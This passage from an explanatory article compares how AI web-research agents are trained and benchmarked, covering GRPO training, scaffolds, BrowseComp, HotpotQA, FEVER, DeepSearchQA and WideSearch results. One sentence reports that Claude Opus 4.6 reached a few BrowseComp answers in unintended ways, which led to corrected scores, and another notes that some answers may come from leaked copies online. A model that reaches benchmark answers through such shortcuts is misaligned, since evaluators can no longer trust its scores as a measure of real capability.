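2. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated selected trajectories that strong open models had produced. More than a fifth of these were longer than 32,000 tokens and used over ten tool calls.
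3. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own trajectories and received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The team finished by averaging the parameters of several versions of the model.

The reinforcement learning used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepResearcher also used. GRPO has no second model to predict the reward. It runs several attempts at the same question and compares each one with the group's average. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt i is

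A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

where R_i is the reward for that attempt and G is the number of attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The team therefore removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly, and brought in harder ones as it improved.

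They tested their training methods in a simulated web built from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, which was cheap and stable. They then did the final training on the live web, through software that stored results, retried failed requests and switched to a backup search service when necessary. The reward rose similarly in both environments. This suggests the simulation was good enough for testing algorithms, but it doesn't show that an agent trained only on Wikipedia would search the live web equally well. The team concluded that the quality of the questions and the stability of the environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

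### Working with a limited context

In the standard ReAct loop, every page the agent reads stays in its context, so a long search eventually fills it. Tongyi DeepResearch can also run in a second mode in which the model keeps rewriting a report on what it has found. At each step it sees only the question, the latest report, its last action and the resulting observation. In the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, this is written as

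S_t, τ_{t+1}, a_{t+1} ~ π(· | S_{t−1}, a_t, o_t)

where S is the report and τ a thought. The model writes the report in its own words, so a mistake in it can affect every later step.

Anthropic's agents use a related method called compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier context once that context reaches a set length. Repeated summaries can lose details. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an alternative for its coding tool Codex. The model keeps notes and can also search its earlier contexts for details the notes left out.

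Testers may prefer to leave such methods out. The scaffold in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments is a typical 2026 design without context management. Its search tool returns up to ten results. Its visit tool takes a page's address and a goal, such as finding an architect's birthplace. A third tool runs Python code, which an agent could use for calculations. Each attempt can use up to 256,000 tokens of context and 250 steps, while WebGPT was limited to 100 actions and ReAct to seven steps on HotpotQA. An agent that used all 250 steps would have only about 1,000 tokens per step, including its own thoughts, so one that reads many long pages will run out of context well before it runs out of steps.

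All 11 models in those experiments used this scaffold, and they scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The lack of context management may have lowered these scores, but it removed one possible reason for the differences between models.

### How much the scaffold changes a score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives BrowseComp results for two scaffolds. The model scored 83.73% as a single agent and 86.57% as a team of agents, a difference of 36 questions. Anthropic corrected both scores slightly downward after it later found that the model had reached a few answers in unintended ways.

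The single agent searched, read pages and ran code. It compacted its context every 50,000 tokens and could use up to 10 million tokens on a question. In the team, a coordinating agent could use up to 1 million tokens. It had no search tools and could only assign tasks to helper agents, each with its own context of 200,000 tokens. The two scaffolds differed in memory and token limits as well as in the number of agents, so the 2.84-point gain can't be credited to teamwork alone.

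Raising the token limit alone, from 1 million to 10 million, clearly improved Opus 4.6's score, although most questions didn't need the full allowance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gained nothing from a higher limit, so a scaffold change can help one model and not another. Anthropic ran the BrowseComp tests with Claude's thinking mode off because the model did better that way, but MiniMax's M2 did worse on the same questions without its earlier thoughts.

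Tongyi DeepResearch gained much more from a larger scaffold. In its "Heavy Mode", several agents research the same question separately and each writes a short report. Another model then reads the reports and gives a final answer. Short reports fit within the context limit, which two or three full trajectories could exceed. R&D World (2026) lists results for two newer Claude models, taken from a later Anthropic system card.

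| Model | BrowseComp, one agent | BrowseComp, several agents | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4% | 58.3% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

A few points can be a large improvement when the starting score is already high, as the last column shows. For Tongyi DeepResearch, part of the gain may come from the running report, which the single agent did not use. Its single-agent score is an average over three attempts, and at least one of the three was right on 59.6% of questions. Heavy Mode came close to that figure without an answer key, although it may have used more or fewer than three agents.

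Differences of this size can change which model ranks first. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Mythos 5 would rank below all three as a single agent and above all three as a team of agents. OpenAI's figures are also each model's best result at any level of effort, which may not be the level a user gets.

A BrowseComp score is therefore a result for one model in one scaffold with one computing budget. Testing every model in the same scaffold makes comparisons fairer but can put some models at a disadvantage. The Tongyi team, for example, trained its model on specific instructions and a fixed set of tools, and lists this as a limitation, so the model may do worse in a different scaffold. Laboratories avoid this problem when they test their models in their own scaffolds, but a difference of two or three points between their results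 could come entirely from the scaffolds.

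## Why question sets built from Wikipedia are an easy test of searching

ReAct's search tests used HotpotQA and FEVER, and HotpotQA also supplied training questions for Search-R1 and DeepResearcher. The people who wrote these questions and claims had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so they settled in advance several things that a web searcher has to find out, such as where the answer is and what to look up first.

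### Building HotpotQA and FEVER

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowdworkers for *HotpotQA*. They started from the links between Wikipedia articles, because a link usually reflects a relation between two subjects. About three-quarters of the time, software picked an article from a hand-checked selection and another article whose first paragraph linked to it. A worker read both first paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both. In the paper's example, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the reader has to identify Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, and then find his birthday. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity.

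For the remaining questions, workers compared two entries from the same list, such as two basketball players. For both kinds of question, they marked the sentences that supported the answer.

Yang and colleagues then set aside the questions that a model of the time answered correctly with high confidence, and drew the test questions from the rest. This made the reading in the test harder but not the searching, since they found that the right paragraphs were about as difficult to locate for the questions they set aside as for the ones they kept.

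*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims. Each annotator received a sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia articles, wrote claims based on it, and then altered those claims, for example by negating them or replacing one person with another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then gave each claim one of FEVER's three labels. Only 12.15% of the claims needed evidence from more than one page.

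The labels reflect what Wikipedia contains, which may differ from what is true. Thorne and colleagues told the claim writers that some of the text might be inaccurate and that checking it was not their job. They also asked for claims to be labelled cautiously. Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because she could hold both citizenships. An agent that labels this claim as refuted is marked wrong.

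### What the question writer settles in advance

One HotpotQA question is about the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament. An agent has to name the team the player plays for, which it can do with two searches.

| Search | What the article contains |
|---|---|
| 2015 Diamond Head Classic | Buddy Hield was the tournament's most valuable player |
| Buddy Hield | Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings |

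The worker who wrote the question could see both paragraphs, so the agent starts with four advantages that the open web doesn't offer.

| Guaranteed in HotpotQA | On the open web | Ability that goes untested |
|---|---|---|
| An answer exists | Perhaps nobody has published one | Deciding when to stop and admit that the search failed |
| A Wikipedia article with a known title holds it | Any page on any site might hold it | Finding a source and judging whether to trust it |
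| The sources agree | Pages may conflict, or repeat the same false claim | Weighing one source against another |
| The wording gives the route | The person asking may not know which facts connect | Working out what to look for |

The first guarantee, that a question can be answered, nearly always holds. In a sample of 100 test and development questions, Yang and colleagues judged 2% to be unanswerable. In FEVER, however, a third of the test claims are labelled "not enough info", so an agent has to recognise when evidence is missing, but only from a single encyclopedia. On the web, it is much harder to tell whether the evidence doesn't exist or the agent hasn't found it.

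Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. Thorne and colleagues read 961 outputs in which their system had given the wrong label or the wrong evidence. In five of them, the system had found text that contradicted the reference evidence. Some of the five came from confusing two things with similar names, and others from real inconsistencies, such as Pakistan's economy being ranked 41st in the world in one article and 42nd in another. Conflicts this rare would barely lower the score of an agent that ignored them.

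The fourth guarantee probably helps a searching agent most. The question about Hield contains the tournament's exact name, because Yang and colleagues required workers to write names in full. It also specifies the two relations to follow, from tournament to player and from player to team. An agent that searches for the tournament and then for whatever name it finds has followed both relations without choosing between alternatives.

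Searching is even easier for comparison questions, because they usually name both subjects. Yang and colleagues tested their model both with ten paragraphs that included the two it needed and with the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, among which it had to find those two. When it had to search, its F1 score fell only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions, but from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions. The system searched only once, so it often missed the article on the bridge entity. A browsing agent can largely avoid this problem by searching again.

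### Shortcuts that researchers found in 2019

Two studies soon showed that many HotpotQA questions didn't require joining facts. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues built a model that read each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it couldn't combine them. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best system they listed scored 69.8.

One example question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was established to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader could go straight to it.

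People could use the same shortcuts. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two paragraphs that were supposed to be necessary. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand.

| What the question requires | Share | With all of Wikipedia to search |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from both paragraphs | 27% | Still needs both |
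| One paragraph, because the other nine offer no plausible alternative | 35% | May need both |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough | 26% | Still needs only one |
| One paragraph, because the question asks for a single fact | 8% | Still needs only one |
| Nothing definite, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% | No change |

ReAct received only the question, not the ten paragraphs, so it could not benefit if they were poorly chosen. The shortcuts in the third and fourth rows would still have worked. For instance, one question asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and describes the founder as an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so an agent can ignore the description and look up the company. If the sample is representative, about a third of bridge questions need only one fact, even when the agent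 has to search for it. Yang and colleagues had estimated about 6% for all questions.

Most comparison questions could not be answered from one paragraph, and the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on them. These questions most reliably require two facts, but they also name both articles needed to answer them.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested an even more limited model, which scored each sentence on its own. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The sentence with the answer, Delhi, also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words without learning the company's name. Picking the right sentence is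 easier than extracting the answer from it, so such a model might answer fewer than 57.2% of the questions correctly.

Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options was right 68.0% of the time, and one that also read the paragraphs was right 70.0% of the time. The wrong options were random names from the paragraphs, so a model could probably rule out many of them as the wrong type of answer. This flaw doesn't affect ReAct's results, because ReAct had to produce its own answers.

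These findings concern small models that had trained on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions and could learn patterns in the set. PaLM had much less opportunity to learn them from ReAct's prompt, which contained six examples. Agents that train on HotpotQA by reinforcement learning, such as Search-R1, have more opportunity than PaLM did.

Other researchers responded with question sets that were harder to answer with shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (2021) joined existing single-fact questions into chains, so that the answer to one became part of the next, and kept the chains that appeared to need every step. Search-R1 scored less than half as high on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA, though part of that gap is probably because it was trained on HotpotQA's questions. But a MuSiQue question still spells out its chain, so an agent has to follow several steps without having to work out what they are.

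### Questions that leave out the route

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), by researchers in Singapore and at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, distinguishes two kinds of hint. A question can describe the steps that lead to the answer, as HotpotQA's questions do, or it can list attributes that together fit only one person or thing. The paper illustrates both kinds with questions whose answer is Graham Cornes.

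| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrates the path | "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" |
| Lists attributes | Which former footballer presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? |
| Gives no hint | "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" |

On the open web, the version without hints is probably the easiest of the three, because many pages about Kane Cornes are likely to name his father. The researchers therefore built a controlled copy of Wikipedia, in which an agent can't take the direct route. They started with a simple question, removed the direct link between its subject and its answer, and looked for the shortest other path through Wikipedia's links. If v_0, v_1, …, v_n are the articles on that path, the software hides each name until the agent reaches the article before it:

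v_i is discoverable ⇔ the agent has visited the page of v_{i−1}

The path for Kane Cornes passes through his brother Chad, Chad's stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's husband Graham. For each question, the researchers checked that a language model failed to answer it from memory, succeeded when given all the evidence, and failed again when any one piece was missing. People then reviewed the questions that passed and kept 200.

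These checks don't always make the answer certain. The husband of a brother's stepmother is usually one's own father, but half-brothers can have different fathers. An agent that didn't assume the brothers share a father would be marked wrong, even though its caution was reasonable.

The environment records which pages an agent visits, so the researchers could measure separate abilities as well as accuracy. They counted an agent as having sufficient knowledge if the pages it visited, together with facts it could recall when asked directly, were enough to answer the question. They also accepted other routes to the answer. One F1 score measures how well the agent turned sufficient knowledge into correct answers. Another, for refusals, is high if the agent declines to answer when it lacks the evidence and rarely declines otherwise. The table shows six of the 25 models they tested, all from 2025.

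| Model | Had sufficient knowledge | Use of knowledge, F1 | Refusal, F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 10.7 | 23.6 | 24.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 53.5% | 15.7 | 0.0 | 18.5% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5% |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same number of correct answers, but Grok-4 was much better at declining to answer when it lacked evidence. GPT-5 had enough knowledge far more often than it answered correctly, so better searching alone would not have fixed most of its errors. An ordinary accuracy score would not show either difference.

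GPT-OSS-120B shows the opposite pattern. It answered 48 questions correctly but had sufficient knowledge for only 32, so at least 16 of its correct answers came without the evidence that the researchers considered necessary. It may have guessed or remembered those answers. The researchers used a different model, Qwen3-235B, to check for answers known from memory, so their check can't rule out that GPT-OSS-120B remembered some.

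The researchers conclude that today's agents are good at following a given path but bad at discovering one. Their results fit this conclusion, but the main experiment tested only questions without hints. The hidden names and the limit of 40 tool calls could also have lowered the scores. Testing the same agents in the same environment, with versions of the same 200 questions that describe the path, would show how much the hints matter.

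### An answer that went out of date

The stored answer to the question about Buddy Hield can also become outdated. HotpotQA's text comes from a copy of Wikipedia made in October 2017, so the answer stays "Sacramento Kings" even if Hield changes teams.

Yao and colleagues found a case like this in ReAct's results. One HotpotQA question asks about the size of a hotel, which had changed since the workers wrote the question. ReAct found the current figure on Wikipedia, but exact match marked it wrong because it differed from the stored answer. An agent that gave the old figure from memory would have been marked correct. Yao and colleagues do not report how many questions have this problem. Search-R1 largely avoids it by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but its tests therefore can't measure how well an agent finds current information.

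### Why researchers still use these sets

Sets like HotpotQA need few resources to run, and every laboratory can use the same questions and the same text. Researchers can therefore change one part of a system and see how the results change. Yao and colleagues could compare ReAct with a version without thoughts because both agents answered the same questions with the same search tool. On the live web, search results might have changed between the two runs.

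The marked sentences also let researchers measure finding and reading separately. Yang and colleagues' model scored 58.3 F1 when it had to pick the facts out of ten paragraphs, 63.6 when it was given only the two necessary paragraphs, and 67.0 when it was given only the supporting sentences. Even perfect selection of the evidence would therefore have raised its score by fewer than nine points, and most of its remaining errors came from how it used the right text. Researchers can't easily run this experiment on the live web because nobody has a complete list of the pages that support an answer.

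Recent work still relies on this kind of control. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the single-fact questions that MuSiQue's chains were built from. A model answers them in order, with each answer filled into the next question, and then answers the original question. MuSiQue labels its 2,417 test questions by number of steps (1,252 have two, 760 have three and 405 have four), so the researchers can see how well a method works on longer chains. The model receives the relevant paragraphs with each question, so this tests reasoning, not search.

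### Hard questions about the same encyclopedia

Wikipedia articles are unusually easy to find and read, but that is only part of why these tests are easy. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) varied both the source and the question in *Needle in the Web*. They took articles from seven websites, extracted factual claims, and replaced specific names with words such as "someone". Each query contained three of these claims, and agents had to find a page that mentioned all three. Easy queries used claims central to the article, and hard queries used the most peripheral ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o with web search succeeded. Each figure is based on about 30 queries.

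| Source of the article | Easy queries | Hard queries |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 86.2% | 12.1% |
| CNN | 35.5% | 3.5% |
| Lonely Planet | 37.5% | 3.1% |

On easy queries, GPT-4o found Wikipedia articles more than twice as often as articles from the other two sites. Wang and colleagues suggest that academic and reference sites have a more consistent structure and less clutter. But the 74-point gap between easy and hard queries for Wikipedia articles was larger than the gap between Wikipedia and either of the other sites.

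Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer test, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*. They picked out 232 BrowseComp questions that English Wikipedia alone can answer and marked the articles that contain the evidence. An agent has to find one of these articles among 25,587,229 documents.

One question, in the researchers' paraphrase, asks for a video game released on some platform in July of a year between 2004 and 2007. Its creator was born in April of a year between 1970 and 1973 and drew the first sketches between 2002 and 2005, and one of its composers was born in June of a year between 1968 and 1971. The answer is LocoRoco. *Demystifying Deep Search* counts the listed attributes as a hint, but the question contains no name to search for. An agent using the Perplexity search engine made 72 searches without finding the article.

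The researchers compared such agents with their own system, SIRA, which has a language model write keyword searches and check them against Wikipedia's categories. They measured how often a marked article appeared among the first 1, 10 or 100 pages each system retrieved.

| System | First page | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity search with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 32.3% |
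| Perplexity search with GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 6.9% | 31.5% |
| SIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 36.1% |
| SIRA with GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 13.1% | 18.5% |

HotpotQA and FEVER are far easier to search. The same study ran BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, using each question or claim as the query. Without a language model, the first ten results contained 61% of the necessary passages for HotpotQA and 67% for FEVER. Those collections hold about five million documents each, which makes the task easier, but the difference in size probably explains only part of such a large gap. HotpotQA questions also contain the names an agent needs to start with, which BrowseComp questions deliberately leave out. The older tests therefore seem to be easy more because of their questions than because they use Wikipedia.

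BrowseComp-Wikipedia measures whether a system finds a marked article, not whether it answers correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered more than 80% of the full BrowseComp set in Anthropic's tests, where it could use the whole web and a much larger budget. A system can also sometimes find the article without searching well. SIRA instructs the model to solve as much of the puzzle as it can before searching, and on the video game question, the model's first keyword search already included the name "LocoRoco".

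## Live-web tests with answers that can be checked

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, lets an agent look for answers anywhere on the live web, not just on Wikipedia. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to verify, according to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page. A language model marks the responses.

### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp's question writers started from a fact and built a question that is hard to solve but easy to check. For the question about the game LocoRoco, for example, a writer can start from the game and look up when it came out, when its creator and one of its composers were born, and when the creator first sketched it. The writer then widens each date into a range of years and leaves out every name.

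Finding the answer from the clues takes much more work. Suppose that 300 games came out in July of the right years. An agent checking them one by one might have to look up each game's creator and then that person's birthday, which is up to 600 lookups. Someone who already suspects LocoRoco needs about four, one for each clue. A better query, such as a search for interviews in which game designers talk about their first sketches, can avoid most of the work. *AgentFugue* (2026), which uses BrowseComp to test groups of agents, says the questions were deliberately written so that no single search can find the answer.

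A question written backwards from its answer may have more than one correct answer. The writer can confirm that LocoRoco fits every clue without knowing whether another game does too, and an agent that found the other game would get no credit. Each extra clue makes a second match less likely but can't rule it out.

People find these questions very hard. For *LiveBrowseComp*, annotators attempted questions from both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions.

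### From half the questions to nine in ten

The early scores below come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a leaderboard from late 2025. Most of the later ones come from Steel.dev, a leaderboard that also records the settings used for each score. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

| Reported | System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% |
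| By November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents | 92.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% |

The top scores are now too close together to rank the models. With 1,266 questions, a score of about 91% has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.7 points, or nine questions. A model's rank also depends on its scaffold, as Claude Mythos 5's results show.

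Different testers seem to get similar results for the same model. OpenAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.4%, and Thinking Machines, another AI company, measured 88.0%. Smaller samples are less dependable. *AgentFugue* used a random 200 of the questions to save computing costs, so an agent that scores 90% would have a margin of error of about four points.

Much smaller models have improved quickly too. AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that anyone can download, scored 84.0% in September 2026. That is higher than nearly every system scored in 2025. Tongyi DeepResearch, which is about the same size, scored 43.4% that year. The two aren't fully comparable, since the Tongyi model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token and the scaffolds differ.

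### What a high score supports

A high BrowseComp score is good evidence of persistence. AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns on a question. LongCat-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Meituan that scored 91.9%, could take 1,024 rounds, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could take 500 steps, compared with WebGPT's 100. Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens per question, or very roughly 7.5 million words, which would take a person about 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Agents rarely need that much, but they can read far more than a person who gives up after two or three hours. The gap between 30% for people and over 90% for agents reflects stamina and reading speed as well as search skill.

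The score is also evidence that an agent can reformulate its queries, because just rewording the question usually won't find the answer. The agent has to guess what kind of page might mention one of the clues, search for that page, and try another clue if the search fails. However, some correct answers may come from memory or from copies of the answers online.

This persistence helps more on these questions than it might elsewhere, for two reasons. First, every question has an answer, as in HotpotQA, so an agent that hasn't found it is always right to keep searching. Second, the clues let an agent check its candidate answers. If it finds a game released in the right month but whose creator was born in the wrong month, it can rule that game out and keep looking. A question about which of two medicines is safer doesn't come with a list of conditions that the right answer must meet.

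Agents that succeed on BrowseComp may not succeed at searches in other languages or in images, audio and video. Aji and colleagues wrote questions that depend on local knowledge and on evidence in eight kinds of material, including maps and scanned documents. The best configuration they tested answered 31.68% of the questions correctly. For about 58% of the questions, none of the five models that used their own built-in search answered correctly. The 25-step limit on most of the agents may explain part of the difference from BrowseComp scores.

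*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test about Korean subjects, gives a less clear result. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 26 of a sample of 60 questions, or 43%, compared with the 84.4% that R&D World reports for it on BrowseComp. But half of the 60 were synthetic questions that the test's developers had optimised to make models fail. Four native Korean speakers, who had up to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI assistants, did better on the synthetic questions than on the other half, so questions that defeat a model can evidently be easier for people.

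### What one short answer leaves out

BrowseComp's format excludes much of what people want from a search. People are more likely to ask how to insulate an old house than to ask which game had a composer born in a certain month. A good answer about insulation takes several paragraphs and depends on the climate, the walls and the budget. The question is ambiguous until the person supplies those details, and two good answers could differ in every sentence. Comparing a short answer with a reference can't measure the quality of an explanation or the decision to ask for more information.

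It also can't show whether an agent has found everything, because the agent can stop once it has an answer that fits all the clues. To find every clinical trial of a drug, an agent must keep searching after the first result, combine lists from several sites, recognise the same trial under two names, and judge when no more are likely to turn up. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, call the lack of tests for these skills the "comprehensiveness gap".

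Their test has 900 prompts in 17 fields. Some have a single answer, and others have a set of answers. One such set is all countries that had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75, and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85% in the World Bank's 2023 data. To check the reference answers, three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing its answer. The team then investigated disagreements and removed ambiguous prompts.

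Like many prompts in the set, the measles example names the source to use. This helps keep the answer stable and makes it possible to decide objectively which countries belong on the list. It also means that, as in HotpotQA, the agent does not have to choose a source, so a high score is stronger evidence of thorough collection than of good judgement about sources.

### Scoring a complete list

Let S be the set of items that an agent submits and G the set of correct items. Precision P is the share of submitted items that are correct, and recall R is the share of correct items that the agent submitted:

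P = |S ∩ G| / |S|, R = |S ∩ G| / |G|

The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). DeepResearcher's reward uses the same formula, but this score counts list items instead of words. For example, suppose a prompt asks for the eight planets of the Solar System.

| Submitted list | Precision | Recall | F1 | DeepSearchQA category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight planets | 8/8 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% | 100% | Fully correct |
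| All eight, plus Pluto | 8/9 = 89% | 8/8 = 100% | 94% | Correct with extraneous answers |
| Six planets | 6/6 = 100% | 6/8 = 75% | 86% | Partially correct |
| Six planets, Pluto and Ceres | 6/8 = 75% | 6/8 = 75% | 75% | Partially correct |
| Pluto and Ceres | 0/2 = 0% | 0/8 = 0% | 0% | Fully incorrect |

An agent could raise its recall by listing every object that might be a planet, but its precision would fall. If it listed only Jupiter and Saturn, its precision would be perfect and its recall 25%, for an F1 of 40%. An answer is "fully correct" only if it has no missing or extra items, which is a much stricter standard than F1.

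These results cover four of the ten systems that Gupta and colleagues report. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined which submitted items matched the reference items.

| System | Fully correct | Complete but with extra items | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
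| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5 |

The remaining 13.7% of the Gemini agent's answers were partially correct. The agent therefore found at least one correct item for nine prompts in ten, but gave exactly the right answer for only two in three. Its failures include stopping too early and adding items that don't belong.

Gupta and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that dedicated research agents do better than reasoning models on their own. Google's agent beat Google's plain model by almost ten points, but GPT-5 Pro nearly matched that agent, and both GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview easily beat the o3 Deep Research agent. The age of the underlying model apparently matters at least as much as whether a system is labeled a research agent.

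The reported failures have different causes. One prompt asked which major US airports had improved their punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, replied that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent had the same problem but went on to other sources and got part of the answer. On another prompt, the Gemini agent found the right European countries but not exact freight figures, and ranked the countries wrongly because it used its own estimates. More searching might have helped with the airport question. On the freight question, the agent needed to recognise that its estimates were too rough to support a ranking.

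The share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. If these are pass@k figures, a user would still have to work out which list was complete. The agent faces the same problem when it decides whether to stop.

### Filling a table with hundreds of facts

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents collect information on a larger scale. Its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, are adapted from real user queries. The agent has to find every item that meets a task's conditions and enter its details in a table. One task asks for each concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells.

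The team dropped any task that a model could answer completely from memory, or that a person finished in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. In a study of 100 of the remaining tasks, people averaged 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task. No single step is difficult, but there are so many that mistakes are likely.

A task counts as a success only if the whole table is right, so an agent can have a success rate near zero even if its tables are mostly correct. If an agent gets each cell right independently with probability q, the chance of a perfect table with c cells is q^c. The average English task has about 939 cells. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time would complete such a table perfectly 39% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time would do so less than once in 10,000 attempts. Actual success rates would be higher because real errors cluster, since one bad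 source can make a whole column wrong.

Wong and colleagues therefore also calculated F1 for whole rows and for individual cells. They gave their agents a search tool and a page reader, and they tested each model both as a single agent and as a team of agents that divided the task.

| System | Perfect tables | F1 for rows | F1 for cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, one agent | 4.5% | 34.0 | 52.6 |
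| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| One person | 20.0% | 69.2 | 82.4 |

The human figures come from ten people who did two tasks each, so 20% means four perfect tables out of 20. They could use any tool, including AI assistants, and take as long as they wanted. Wong and colleagues say that several people checking each other's work could reach nearly 100%.

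The agents' recall was well below their precision, so they missed more than they got wrong. They also read far fewer pages than people did. The single o3 agent averaged 13 searches and opened six pages per task, and the team of o3 agents opened 16, while people consulted 44. Wong and colleagues found that agents often failed to break a request into enough separate searches, or gave up after a search returned too little. An agent can also score zero for a reason unrelated to searching, if its table has the wrong columns or invalid formatting.

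These systems date from 2025, before any model in the score history above had reached 80% on BrowseComp. Newer agents, which can take hundreds of steps, should do better on both tests, since much of the shortfall came from stopping early. But extra steps alone won't fix lists that include too many items. In *TaxoBench* (2026), research agents had to find the papers that experts cited on a topic. The best agent in the main experiment found 20.9% of them, and the best of three newer agents in a re-test found only 25.1%. The newer agents found more mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. These figures may somewhat understate the agents' performance, because two experts surveying the same topic would not cite exactly the same papers.

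## Tests with noisy pages, conflicting sources and open-ended requests

An agent can check its answer to a BrowseComp question against the clues in the question. The answers to many ordinary searches are harder to check, because the results are misleading or the person hasn't said exactly what they want. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 focus on these two problems.

Noise is anything in the search results that makes the right answer harder to find or recognise. Suppose someone asks who now owns the Skerrow lighthouse, the invented example used earlier.

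| Kind of noise | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant results | A page about the Skerrow Lighthouse Hotel | The agent names the hotel's owner |
| Near-duplicates | Ten travel sites with the same copied paragraph | One mistake looks like ten independent confirmations |
| Outdated pages | A 2012 article names the harbour board, which has since sold the building | The agent names a former owner |
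| Contradictory sources | A register names a trust, and a newspaper names the council | The agent picks the wrong one, or hides the conflict |
| Evidence in images, video or audio | The owner's name appears only on a sign in a photograph | The agent reads the text and misses the name |

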